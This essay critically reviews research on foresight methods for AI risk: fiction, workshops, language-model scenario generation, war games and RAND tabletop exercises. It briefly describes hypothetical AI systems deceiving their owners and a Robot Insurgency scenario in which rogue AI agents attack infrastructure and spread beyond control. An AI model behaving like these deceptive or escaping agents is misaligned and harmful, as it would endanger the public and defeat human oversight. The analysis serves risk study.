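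Mullen, Johnson and Salas's (1991) meta-analysis, *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found that talking groups generally produced fewer and lower-quality ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

Workshops can miss ideas, as happened with the design fictions about news apps. Kiskola and colleagues held two workshops, each lasting two hours with six or seven researchers, and nobody suggested adapting a video to several viewers at once. The lead author thought of it later while expanding the ideas alone, and it became the story about the couple and their television. This is not a fair comparison, because a week alone allows far more thought than two hours in a group. But a facilitator could get some of the same benefit by asking everyone to write in silence first. Discussion is still useful afterwards,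 especially when each person knows something the others do not.

### How examples steer the imagination

Reading a story before listing risks also gives people examples, which can influence what they think of next. In research published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine animals on other planets. Even when Ward told them to use their wildest imagination, they tended to draw symmetrical creatures with sense organs and limbs. People who said they had based their creatures on a particular Earth species were the least inventive.

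That pattern might only mean that less creative people rely more on familiar animals. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, therefore showed some students three invented creatures, each with four legs, two antennae and a tail. These students looked at the examples for 90 seconds, then had 20 minutes to draw as many new and different creatures as they could. On average, each of the three features appeared in 24% of their creatures, compared with 11% in a control group that saw no examples. The examples changed what students imagined without changing how many creatures they drew, which was about three per person in both groups.

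In a later experiment, Smith and colleagues warned some students that examples restrict creativity and asked them to make their creatures as different from the examples as possible. These students still used the examples' features 33% of the time, compared with 25% for students who saw the examples without a warning and 16% for those who saw none. The gap between 33% and 25% could easily be chance, but the warning didn't remove the examples' influence. A facilitator who hands out a story and then asks people to think beyond it may have no more success.

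People can also copy what an example leaves out. Smith and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Jansson and Smith in which designers working on a measuring cup for blind people tended to leave out an overflow device if they had seen an example without one. Similarly, a story about an AI disaster with no regulator in it might make readers less likely to think about regulators.

An example's general theme can also influence what people invent. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed participants examples whose shared features suggested hostility, and the participants gave their own creations hostile features that were in none of the examples. Similarly, after reading about an AI system that deceives its owners, people might invent many new risks that all involve deception. They would seem creative to anyone counting details, even though they had considered only one kind of danger.

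But examples don't always narrow people's thinking. *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work* (Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer, 2012) reports the benefit stated in its title. The effect also depends on how the examples are presented. In *Formulating or Fixating* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), people did worse on a problem when they saw examples in a plain list than when they saw them placed among the options they were exploring. The list was associated with more fixation on the examples, while people who saw them in context tended to use them to understand the problem as a whole.

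This research supports two opposite predictions about fiction. A story may show readers a kind of harm they had never considered, and explain its causes well enough for them to think of other harms. Or it may fix their attention on its own plot. Readers will probably mention the harms in the story more often in both cases, so the way to tell the predictions apart is to look at the harms the story leaves out. Readers should name more of these if fiction widens their thinking, and fewer if it narrows it.

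### A test with stories about healthcare AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, randomly divided 45 people into three groups of 15. Most were students or professionals in technical fields. Everyone filled in part of a model card, a document that describes an AI system's purpose and limitations. They had to give at least two examples of how a system might help people and at least two of how it might harm them.

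The control group did this after a short tutorial. The second group first read two brief stories about one AI system, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. The third group discussed its stories for about 15 minutes with a language model that played experts, such as a doctor and an AI engineer. These participants could ask questions, and the program offered prompts about what might go wrong.

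A language model also wrote the stories. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, software called MoodCapture reads a student's face before an online therapy session and reports a low risk of depression. The student is smiling to hide her distress. Her therapist trusts the score, skips the questions about suicide and gives her advice on managing her time.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms that people named into 17 types, such as privacy violations and stereotyping. They then measured how evenly each group had spread its answers, using Shannon entropy:

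H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that are of type i, and the sum covers every type the group used. If all the answers are of one type, the entropy is 0. If they are divided equally among four types, each share is 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. Eight equally used types give 3 bits. An entropy of H bits therefore represents the same variety as 2ᴴ equally used types, which is easier to picture than bits.

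| Group | Harms named | Types used | Share in the control group's three commonest types | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally used types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 7 | 79% | 2.33 | 5 |
| Stories only | 69 | 10 | 61% | 2.93 | 8 |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 17 | 43% | 3.70 | 13 |

Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that people without stories focused mainly on privacy and well-being (79.1%). That figure also includes a third type of harm, the loss of services or benefits. Privacy and well-being alone make up about 55%.

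The groups named similar numbers of harms, so the stories mostly changed which harms people chose. The control group mentioned damage to health or well-being 20 times and privacy 14 times, compared with 11 and 8 times in the discussion group. Seven types of harm, including economic loss and cultural harms, appeared only in the discussion group, but they made up 15 of its 68 answers, and three of them appeared only once.

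Small counts like these depend heavily on how the researchers classified each answer. Two people classified the answers, and their agreement on harms was 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues call this moderate. Different coders might well have moved several answers from one type to another, and a type with a single answer could easily have disappeared.

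The reported significance tests are not much help because they give t-values as large as 685, which is implausible for 45 people. The tests probably treated many computer-generated resamples of the same answers as new data. The counts allow a rough check instead. Each person named about four harms, which are probably related. Even allowing for this, the fall from 79% to 43% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 79% to 61% after stories alone could well be.

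The third group probably gave more varied answers, but the experiment can't show that the stories were responsible. Both story groups saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harms and spent longer on the session. The third group also had the simulated experts and their prompts. No group had the discussion without the stories, so discussing only the description of each system might have worked just as well.

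Participants may also have repeated what they had read. Zhao and colleagues quote some who said the stories had made them notice "the lack of cultural context" and the "masking of feelings". The MoodCapture story is about a person masking her feelings, and the instructions for generating scenarios told the language model to consider cultural context. Learning about a harm from a story is still useful, but the list of risks then depends on what the story's author thought of. Zhao and colleagues did not separate the harms participants had read about from those they added themselves, a comparison needed to decide between the two predictions.

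The entropy figures also don't show whether stories broadened any one person's thinking, because they measure the variety in each group's pooled answers. Each person in the story groups read about one of three systems: a device that listens to older people with dementia, an app that estimates carbohydrates from photographs of meals, or MoodCapture. If each person had only copied the harms from their own story, the group's answers would still have been varied, so entropy can rise even when every individual has a narrower view.

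The stories may have had blind spots. Zhao and colleagues' full list of harms has 21 types, but their count includes only 17, apparently because nobody in any group, including the control group, mentioned the rest. The missing types include environmental damage and wide economic effects such as job losses, which a five-sentence story about a patient and a doctor is unlikely to bring to mind. Since the control group apparently missed these harms too, the stories may simply have failed to help people think of them.

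Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured breadth, not whether the harms were plausible, serious or preventable. The value of breadth depends on the list's purpose. If a hospital wants a checklist, one mention of a harm is enough, so a group that finds 17 types is more useful than one that finds 7. But evenly spread answers have no special value for deciding where to spend a safety budget, because the control group may have been right that most of the danger lay in harm to patients' well-being, loss of privacy and poor service.

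The stories also widened the range of benefits people named, from the equivalent of about 5 equally used types to 9 with stories alone and 15 with stories and discussion. This is encouraging because people who describe only bad outcomes tend to overestimate them. Other workshops could easily copy the precaution of pairing each story about harm with one about benefits.

A better experiment would add a group that has the discussion without the stories, and another that reads the same harms as a plain list. Researchers would count only the harms participants named that were not in the material they had read. They could also use a product whose failures are already on record, as in the torpedo experiment on premortems, to see whether the extra ideas included what actually went wrong.

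### Games, writers' rooms and written scenarios

In other formats, participants write the fiction themselves. In Judgment Call, a 2019 game for technology teams, each player receives cards specifying a person affected by a product, an ethical principle and a star rating. The player then writes an imaginary review of the product from that person's point of view. For a hiring tool, a player might have to write a one-star review as an applicant who believes the tool treated her unfairly. The cards make players consider people and principles they might not have chosen, but don't prompt them to consider anyone missing from the deck.

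The Black Mirror Writers Room, which Klassen and Fiesler described in 2022, is an exercise named after a television series about technology going wrong. Groups of computing students pitch an episode in which an existing technology has developed a little further. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) classifies the exercise's purpose as provoking ethical reflection. That is a reasonable aim for a course, but a group may spend the whole session thinking carefully about one dilemma and identify only one risk. The series also supplies a strong theme, and Marsh and colleagues' results suggest that students might therefore find it hard to imagine undramatic harms, such as slightly worse decisions about millions of loans.

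Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos study public views of AI chatbots by asking people to write short stories about how the technology could affect life, then sorting the effects the stories describe. Everyone can write at the same time, which avoids the main problem with talking groups, where people have to wait for a turn. However, anything participants read about the technology beforehand may act as an example. The results show what people expect or fear, which is useful to a government that wants to know public concerns, but they do not establish how likely those concerns are to come true.

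Barnett and colleagues describe a project in which three of them used scenarios written by a language model to examine a policy under the European Union's AI Act. They later gave the scenarios to members of the public, who suggested their own policies. A story can help even if it reveals no new risks, because it gives people without technical training something concrete to respond to.

Whoever selects the stories can also narrow the range of ideas again. Kiskola and colleagues drafted 12 design fictions and reduced them to six, mostly keeping ideas that came up repeatedly in their workshops. Common ideas are good material for discussion, but for finding overlooked risks, it would make more sense to keep some ideas that only one person suggested.

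People may notice a risk but leave it out of the final document. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nunes and colleagues in which model cards prompted people to think about the ethics of their development decisions, but those people recorded only the decisions they considered ethical. A researcher who counted the risks on the finished cards would have missed some of what the exercise made people consider. However, noticing a risk does little to help a company that relies on the cards unless someone records it.

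### What computing researchers study

Barnett and colleagues studied how computing researchers use scenarios. They searched ten years of papers in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. From 555 records, they kept 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. An average of two of these papers appeared each year from 2015 to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one from 2022 or later.

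| Main purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what users and other affected people need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore reactions to novel technologies | 5 |

Only 10 of the 59 papers were mainly about finding risks, so the method's popularity is little evidence of how well it helps people find them. Many of the others had goals that a longer list of harms would not help with. For example, a researcher who wants to know what older people expect of a voice assistant may learn this from one well-chosen story.

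Barnett and colleagues also recorded who judged the scenarios in each paper and how expert the judges were. But a panel's judgment that a scenario is plausible and worrying doesn't show that it helped anyone notice a risk they would otherwise have missed. The review does not count how many papers compared scenarios with another method, so it cannot show exactly how rare such tests are. Most of the studies it describes, though, report what people thought of a technology or of the exercise. In one, a participant who had used scenarios to foresee AI harms asked, "Why the heck didn't we think like this before?" The participant's enthusiasm doesn't show that people found more harms than they would have with a checklist.

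The people who write the scenarios often evaluate them too. In 17 of the papers, participants helped create the scenarios but had less authority than the researchers, and in 12 of those papers the creators were also the evaluators. This makes sense when the aim is to give a community a say in its own future, but it is a weak test of whether scenarios help people find risks, because people who have just come up with some risks are unlikely to notice the ones they missed.

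A third of the 59 papers used workshops to produce scenarios, including 12 of those 17. Some of these workshops may have given people time to write alone, but any that relied on open discussion probably lost ideas while people waited their turn to speak. Researchers could easily fix this by having participants write down their ideas alone first.

Changing who takes part might widen the range of risks identified more than changing the format. In 64% of the papers, people without professional expertise in the technology wrote, helped to write or judged the scenarios. One study asked tenants in social housing about the security of smart devices in their homes, and another used spoken scenarios with blind people. A tenant whose landlord controls the door lock may think of a danger that would not occur to a room of engineers, with or without a story. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly had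 technical backgrounds, so a more varied group might have raised some of the harms their stories introduced, even without the stories. An experiment could compare the two approaches by giving stories to a group of engineers and none to an equally large group of engineers, nurses and patients.

### Experiments in simulated futures

The "science fiction science" Rahwan and colleagues propose can provide the controlled comparisons most of this work lacks. It tests how people behave in an imagined future, rather than asking them to list its dangers. Suppose a company wants to know whether staff would overrule an AI manager that gave a harmful order. Researchers could have people do paid work under a simulated manager, randomly vary one feature, such as whether it explains its orders, and count how many people obey in each version. The experiment could produce a result the researchers didn't expect,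 whereas an author decides how a story ends.

An experiment needs an idea to test, and fiction can supply many ideas with little effort. A workshop might produce 30 stories about AI managers, several of which assume that workers will stop questioning the AI's orders once it has been right often enough. An experiment could check that assumption. If most participants kept questioning the orders, the events in those stories would still be possible, but a company would have less reason to base its plans on them. Stories used this way can be useful even if they are improbable, because researchers can reject some of their assumptions later.

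The approach works best when a technology is close enough for researchers to know roughly what they are simulating. The Moral Machine could ask about driverless cars because people already understood what such a car would do. With a less mature technology, researchers have to invent its abilities, its price, who controls it and what the law allows. Each of these choices could change how people behave. Researchers could run several versions with different assumptions, but they would need more participants and would still cover only the possibilities they had thought of.

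Some advanced systems may be impossible to imitate. An actor or a simple program can play an AI manager that assigns shifts, but nobody can convincingly play a system that reasons far better than any human. Participants would react to a description of its abilities, and people are not always good at predicting how they would respond to something they have never encountered. Participants also know the experiment will end. Someone who questions a simulated manager for an hour might stop questioning a real one after five years, particularly if everyone else in the office had stopped too.

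These experiments also measure only what people do, which is just part of the danger from AI. They could show whether an operator would ignore a warning about a faulty system, but not whether the system would develop the fault. A few hundred participants also cannot reproduce an arms race or a financial crisis, where the harm comes from many organisations reacting to one another. For these risks, researchers can at best test individual steps of a story, such as whether officials become more willing to skip a safety check when told that a rival is ahead.

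## Can language models do the imagining?

Rahwan and colleagues doubt that simulations reveal much about a technology that is still only a concept, because people struggle to imagine it. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (2026), Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues asked whether language models could do the imagining instead. They chose four products: a chatbot companion, which is already in wide use; a soft toy that answers children's questions about science; a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative; and a "death app", which exists only as an idea and would match people seeking to end their lives with service providers.

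### The Futures Wheel, by hand and by machine

The Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn introduced in the early 1970s, needs only paper and a pen. Participants write a change in the middle of the page, its consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in the next ring, usually stopping after three rings. The rings are meant to draw attention to indirect effects.

In the automated version, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, played six participants. They differed only in one phrase of the prompt, which described the participant as alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic about AI. None saw the others' answers. The participants had to name consequences of any kind in the first two rounds and "systemic" ones in the third, meaning consequences that significantly affect international markets, public health, safety, fundamental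 rights or society as a whole. Each participant then labelled its own results as risks, benefits or unclear, and another model removed duplicates. A run took about two minutes and cost less than ten cents, and Fröhling and colleagues did 30 runs for each product.

One of their chains for the griefbot goes like this:

1. Families make avatars of dead relatives part of their daily communication, and the law begins to regulate how the dead may be represented.
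2. Relatives fall out and sue one another over misuse of the avatars.
3. The lawsuits overload the courts, and society fragments.

The first two steps are easy to believe, since families already go to court over wills. The third would require an enormous number of lawsuits, and nothing in the chain indicates where they would come from. The model was prompted to state each consequence as "a present certainty, not as a future possibility", so readers can't tell from the wording that the last step is much less likely than the others. The chain may still be useful, because it raises the question of who should control a dead person's avatar. Legislators could work on that even if court caseloads never noticeably increase.

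An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. The model labelled 32 and 58 of these as risks, and 27 and 47 remained after it removed duplicates.

Fröhling and colleagues added the personas because, in a pilot without them, over 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. With the personas, the share was about 37% for the toy and 53% for the griefbot. Pessimistic personas produced mostly risks, and optimistic ones produced more benefits. The balance between good and bad outcomes therefore depended heavily on the six personas the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how dangerous a product is.

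### What people came up with

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each filled in a Futures Wheel on screen, working alone. In each group, 24 people had no AI help, and 18 could ask a chatbot for ideas or press a button to generate them. Fröhling and colleagues' totals are inconsistent, so the table below is based on a count of the risks in their printed lists.

| Product | Model | Experts without AI | Laypeople without AI | Experts with AI | Laypeople with AI |
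|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 21 | 10 | 4 | None listed | None listed |
| AI toy | 27 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Griefbot | 31 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Death app | 24 | 11 | 9 | 20 | 7 |

By this count, the model always produced the longest list. But the paper's tables of risks by topic give very different totals. In those tables, experts without AI identified 30 risks for the chatbot companion, compared with the model's 25, and experts and laypeople who had AI help identified 33 each for the griefbot. The model's lead in numbers is therefore uncertain. It also matters less than it seems, because running the model again to get a longer list costs only a few cents.

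Panels of experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. The next table gives the results for the three products with a full comparison. It combines the risks from experts with those from laypeople.

| Rating | Product | Model | People without AI | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged systemic | AI toy | 86% | 68% | 54% |
| | Griefbot | 78% | 52% | 66% |
| | Death app | 78% | 63% | 63% |
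| Likelihood (1 to 5) | AI toy | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| | Griefbot | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| | Death app | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.69 |

Raters judged the model's risks systemic more often than the experts' for every product. Likelihood ratings differed clearly in only two cases, the griefbot without AI help and the toy with it, and in both, raters judged the model's risks more likely. These ratings don't support the statement in Fröhling and colleagues' abstract that the experts' risks were judged more likely than the model's.

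The raters didn't find the model's risks more novel, either. Average novelty was about 2.9 out of 5 for the model and between 2.8 and 3.1 for people without AI. The raters found people's risks easier to understand, and for the toy and the death app, they thought the risks from people without AI were more specific to the product.

Fröhling and colleagues had a model sort the risks into six topics: political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. They measured spread with a rescaled version of the entropy that Zhao and colleagues used for healthcare harms, so their scores can also be converted to an equivalent number of equally used topics. For the griefbot, this was 3.6 topics for the model and 1.5 for people without AI. The gap was smaller for the death app (3.9 and 3.4). For the toy, people had the wider spread (2.4, compared with 2.1 for the model). The human figures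 come from a table labelled as laypeople's risks, but its totals match the printed lists for laypeople and experts combined, so the label is probably wrong. Neither the model nor these participants raised any environmental risks.

### The nineteen additions

Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven "domain leaders" about the three less mature products. The term overstates their seniority, since four were doctoral candidates, but most of the seven had worked on closely related subjects, such as digital avatars of the dead or AI in palliative care. They dismissed some of the model-generated risks as vague or not really caused by the product. One said that data breaches happen with "anything with AI".

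They then added 19 risks of their own: six for the toy, six for the griefbot and seven for the death app. A child might tell only the toy about being abused, so no adult ever finds out. Blackmailers might exploit what mourners tell a griefbot. Local authorities might use a death app to pressure vulnerable people. Both leaders who discussed the toy pointed out that its widespread adoption could add to electronic waste, an environmental risk everyone else had missed.

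These additions are more useful than most of the model's list. A toy company that reads about undisclosed abuse knows it has to decide what the toy should do when a child reveals something serious, but it can do very little with "social isolation among children is widespread". However, the leaders made their additions after going through the model's risks, and several said the list spared them from starting with a blank page, so it is unclear how many of the 19 they would have thought of without it.

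### Why the comparison favours the model

The third prompt defined a systemic consequence and required several, so the high share of systemic risks partly shows that the model followed instructions. Some of the difference is also in wording. One layperson wrote of the chatbot companion, "Human support networks fail". The model wrote "Traditional social support networks weaken globally", which is much the same worry but sounds systemic because of the word "globally".

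The prompt for removing duplicates limited matches to items with "exactly the same meaning", which left much repetition. At least three of the 21 risks for the chatbot companion amount to worsening mental health straining health services. The human lists went through the same process and also contain repeats, but a model that fluently rephrases a few themes probably benefits more from a strict definition of a duplicate.

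The participants came from a paid survey website. They worked alone, which was not necessarily a disadvantage, since Diehl and Stroebe found that people list more ideas alone than in groups. But they had no chance to discuss and develop their ideas afterwards, and if each person worked on one product, there were only about six experts and six laypeople per product in each condition. A team that had spent a month on griefbots would be harder for a language model to match.

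Different panels also rated the two sets, with 170 experts scoring the model's risks and 120 scoring the human ones. Fröhling and colleagues screened both panels in the same way, but a rater who sees only sweeping global risks may use the scale differently from one who has just read a risk such as "Children will remain stupid". Small differences in the averages would mean more if each rater had scored a mixture of both sets.

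The biggest gap is that nobody checked whether any of the risks had occurred, although chatbot companions have been in use long enough to provide evidence. High ratings show only that experts find a risk plausible.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) compares machine-made scenarios with what actually happened, although its program follows rules written by an analyst and does not use a language model. The program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and worked out what could follow within five events. Its scenarios put 5 of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war over the next five years. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But the researchers knew which wars had broken out when they published, and anyone following the news in 2021 could have ruled out many of the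 pairs.

Language models have a similar problem, because their training data may describe what happened to a product. A fair test would use a product launched after the model's training data ends. Researchers would store the model's list of possible harms and one from a human team, then check a few years later which list included more of the harms that occurred.

### The same ideas for everyone

A model can produce a varied list of risks but give everyone the same list. In Fröhling and colleagues' 30 runs, the mix of topics hardly changed, and few new risks appeared after about 20 runs. Two other models they tried, including the larger GPT-5, also produced mostly social consequences and almost no environmental ones.

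The best-known evidence on whether AI makes people's ideas more alike comes from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received story ideas from an AI model. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), the ideas led evaluators to rate individual stories as more creative, but made different writers' stories more alike. The same pattern appears in brainstorming, according to a reanalysis described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). In the most extreme result, only 6% of the toy designs people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it.

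In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) had ten models write stories by themselves from 44 prompts on an online writing forum, where people had posted their own stories in response. The models included leading ones from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Thennal and Hatzel then compared the plots three at a time, asking which of two stories was closer to a third. When the third story was by a person and the choice was between a person's story and a model's, the person's story was closer only 31% of the time. The models seem to write something like an average story, which has a little in common with everyone's. Telling a model what to avoid, or making its word choices more random, barely helped.

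An open-ended request can make the repetition obvious. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked one of Google's smaller models to "write a story", half of the 20,000 results contained a lighthouse. A workshop would give a model far more context, so this result exaggerates the problem.

There is less evidence about scenarios. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared model-written scenarios with human ones. Experts could not tell them apart, but GPT-4 used the narrowest vocabulary, and the models' scenarios differed little between time horizons, for example when describing Europe's ecology in 2030 and in 2050. These models are several generations old. Newer ones may handle dates better, but their scenarios are not necessarily more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found preliminary signs that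 models' creative output has become more alike over three years.

Sameness in model output matters most when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose ten agencies each have a 30% chance of noticing a particular risk. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If all ten use a model that gives them the same list, the chance is still 30%. If that list omits the risk, no agency would have reason to suspect that the other nine had missed it too.

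Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind* found that separately trained models also tend to give similar answers. Having models discuss the question may make matters worse. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that groups of models in conversation consistently narrowed the range of meanings they explored, so Fröhling and colleagues were probably right to keep their personas apart.

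*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of people working with AI tested only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, so other arrangements may preserve more variety. For example, people could list risks themselves first, then use the model's list to look for gaps.

### A model as the adversary

Models can also play a character in an exercise that people run. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a war game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The game was about the Arctic, but a model could also play a rival state or a reckless developer in exercises about AI crises, where people usually play the opponents.

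The game began with Russia anchoring a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. Over five turns, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of institutions such as the defence ministry, and the risks of escalation, then choose a single national response. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This divided the NATO players. Some wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

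The players and four outside specialists on Russia recognised much of this behaviour. Their main complaint was that the model was too sensible. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, and one specialist noted that the Kremlin is not always associated with logic and restraint. Some participants also thought the model kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. It made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it rarely explained why it chose one action over another.

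The prompt partly explains the restraint, because it penalised escalation and contained nothing about Vladimir Putin's personality. A better prompt might produce a more volatile Russia, but its designers would then be deciding how volatile Russia is, which is one of the things a war game is supposed to explore. Wolfe also suggests that models trained on large amounts of text tend towards reasoned, consensus-style answers. If so, officials who practise against them may be badly prepared for an opponent who is frightened, proud or misinformed.

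Wolfe concludes that the model was good at forcing the kind of difficult choices a human team would create. No human team played Russia for comparison, so this is a judgement rather than a measurement. The model's quick replies also put the players under pressure, but an unrealistic opponent could do that just as well.

### How practitioners use AI

The World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries in mid-2025 for the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), and two-thirds were using AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it to analyse trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for emerging issues. The respondents came from the two organisations' networks and a foundation in Dubai, so they may not be typical of the profession.

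Most respondents were not asking AI to imagine the future for them. When users described its benefits, 39% of the answers concerned saving time, compared with 12% for ideas and creativity and 10% for building scenarios. The most common worry, at 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Respondents also complained that AI draws on existing knowledge and struggles to identify unlikely events and possible disruptions, a serious weakness in a tool for thinking about the future.

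Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it highly useful or essential, compared with 16% of those who had not. The World Economic Forum takes this to mean that experience makes people value AI more. It could equally mean that people who found it disappointing stopped using it, or that those who expected little never started. The survey did not assess the quality of respondents' scenarios.

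UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* gives an anecdote in which AI turned a manufacturer's bland supply-chain stories into a vivid account of a year-long geopolitical blockade. The new version prompted executives, who had not acted before, to pay for local suppliers. That may have been a wise investment, but the anecdote gives no sign that the model had found new evidence that a blockade was likely. A frightening story about a much less likely event might have persuaded the executives to spend the money just as well.

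## What do tabletop exercises about AI show?

The executives who paid for local suppliers had only read about a blockade. In a tabletop exercise, they would have had to decide how to respond to one while colleagues argued for other responses. RAND runs such exercises in a series called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 sessions in about a year, built around nine invented crises, and says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

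### Two hours of Robot Insurgency

One of the nine crises is an attack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session for 10 to 16 players, who do not need to prepare. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it.

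In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack against driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss who it might be, how the United States should respond and how to prevent another attack. RAND supplies some possible responses, which the players treat as advice from their staff.

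The second turn takes place a week later. Players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and nobody knows their goals. The players review their earlier advice, then decide what to recommend now.

RAND ran this crisis four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The other 17 were current or former government officials, but 11 of them played in the same session, so the results mostly show what analysts would do as officials.

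The players' advice depended on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The government could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so some players in every session wanted a faster way to identify attackers.

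Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every session, they wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but doubted that the government could identify them or switch them off. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

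Two of the groups discussed what the public should do, but neither reached a consensus. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the players. RAND's writers hid the attacker's identity in the first turn and invited players to discuss who was responsible, so almost any group would have found attribution important. Notetakers also recorded capabilities that the discussion only implied, which left room for their own judgement. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because an official could easily write separate plans for a Chinese attack and a rogue AI without noticing that the first steps of one would ruin the other.

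### The same requests in different crises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions about a race to build AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions about biological weapons, with 119 players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet.

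| Exercise | Invented crisis | What players had to judge | Some of their main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Who is attacking, and whether more attacks will follow | Rapid analysis of AI systems, resilient infrastructure, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then an American company says it has AGI and asks for government support | Whether the technical claims are true, and whether being first brings a lasting advantage | Government expertise on advanced AI, a framework for working with AI companies |
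| Viral Uplift | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Whether AI transforms biological threats or only adds to them, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups | Biological surveillance and early warning, better intelligence |
| European sessions | Criminals use FlowGPT, a model whose developer the government has funded, for cyberattacks, then a rival releases the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards | When the attacks become a national crisis, and whether to act against a company the state has backed | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent testing of AI, more information from developers |

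Players in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European sessions all wanted governments to understand AI systems better themselves and to have working arrangements with developers before a crisis. Players asked just as often for plans prepared in advance. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more AI expertise in government, stronger infrastructure and more war games.

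This agreement is some evidence that the gaps are real, since French officials and American analysts have different jobs and governments. But the exercises are not independent. RAND Europe developed the European sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and the sessions followed the same "Day After" format. Each crisis also made certain resources valuable, so officials with no reliable way to tell how dangerous FlowGPT is will naturally ask for one.

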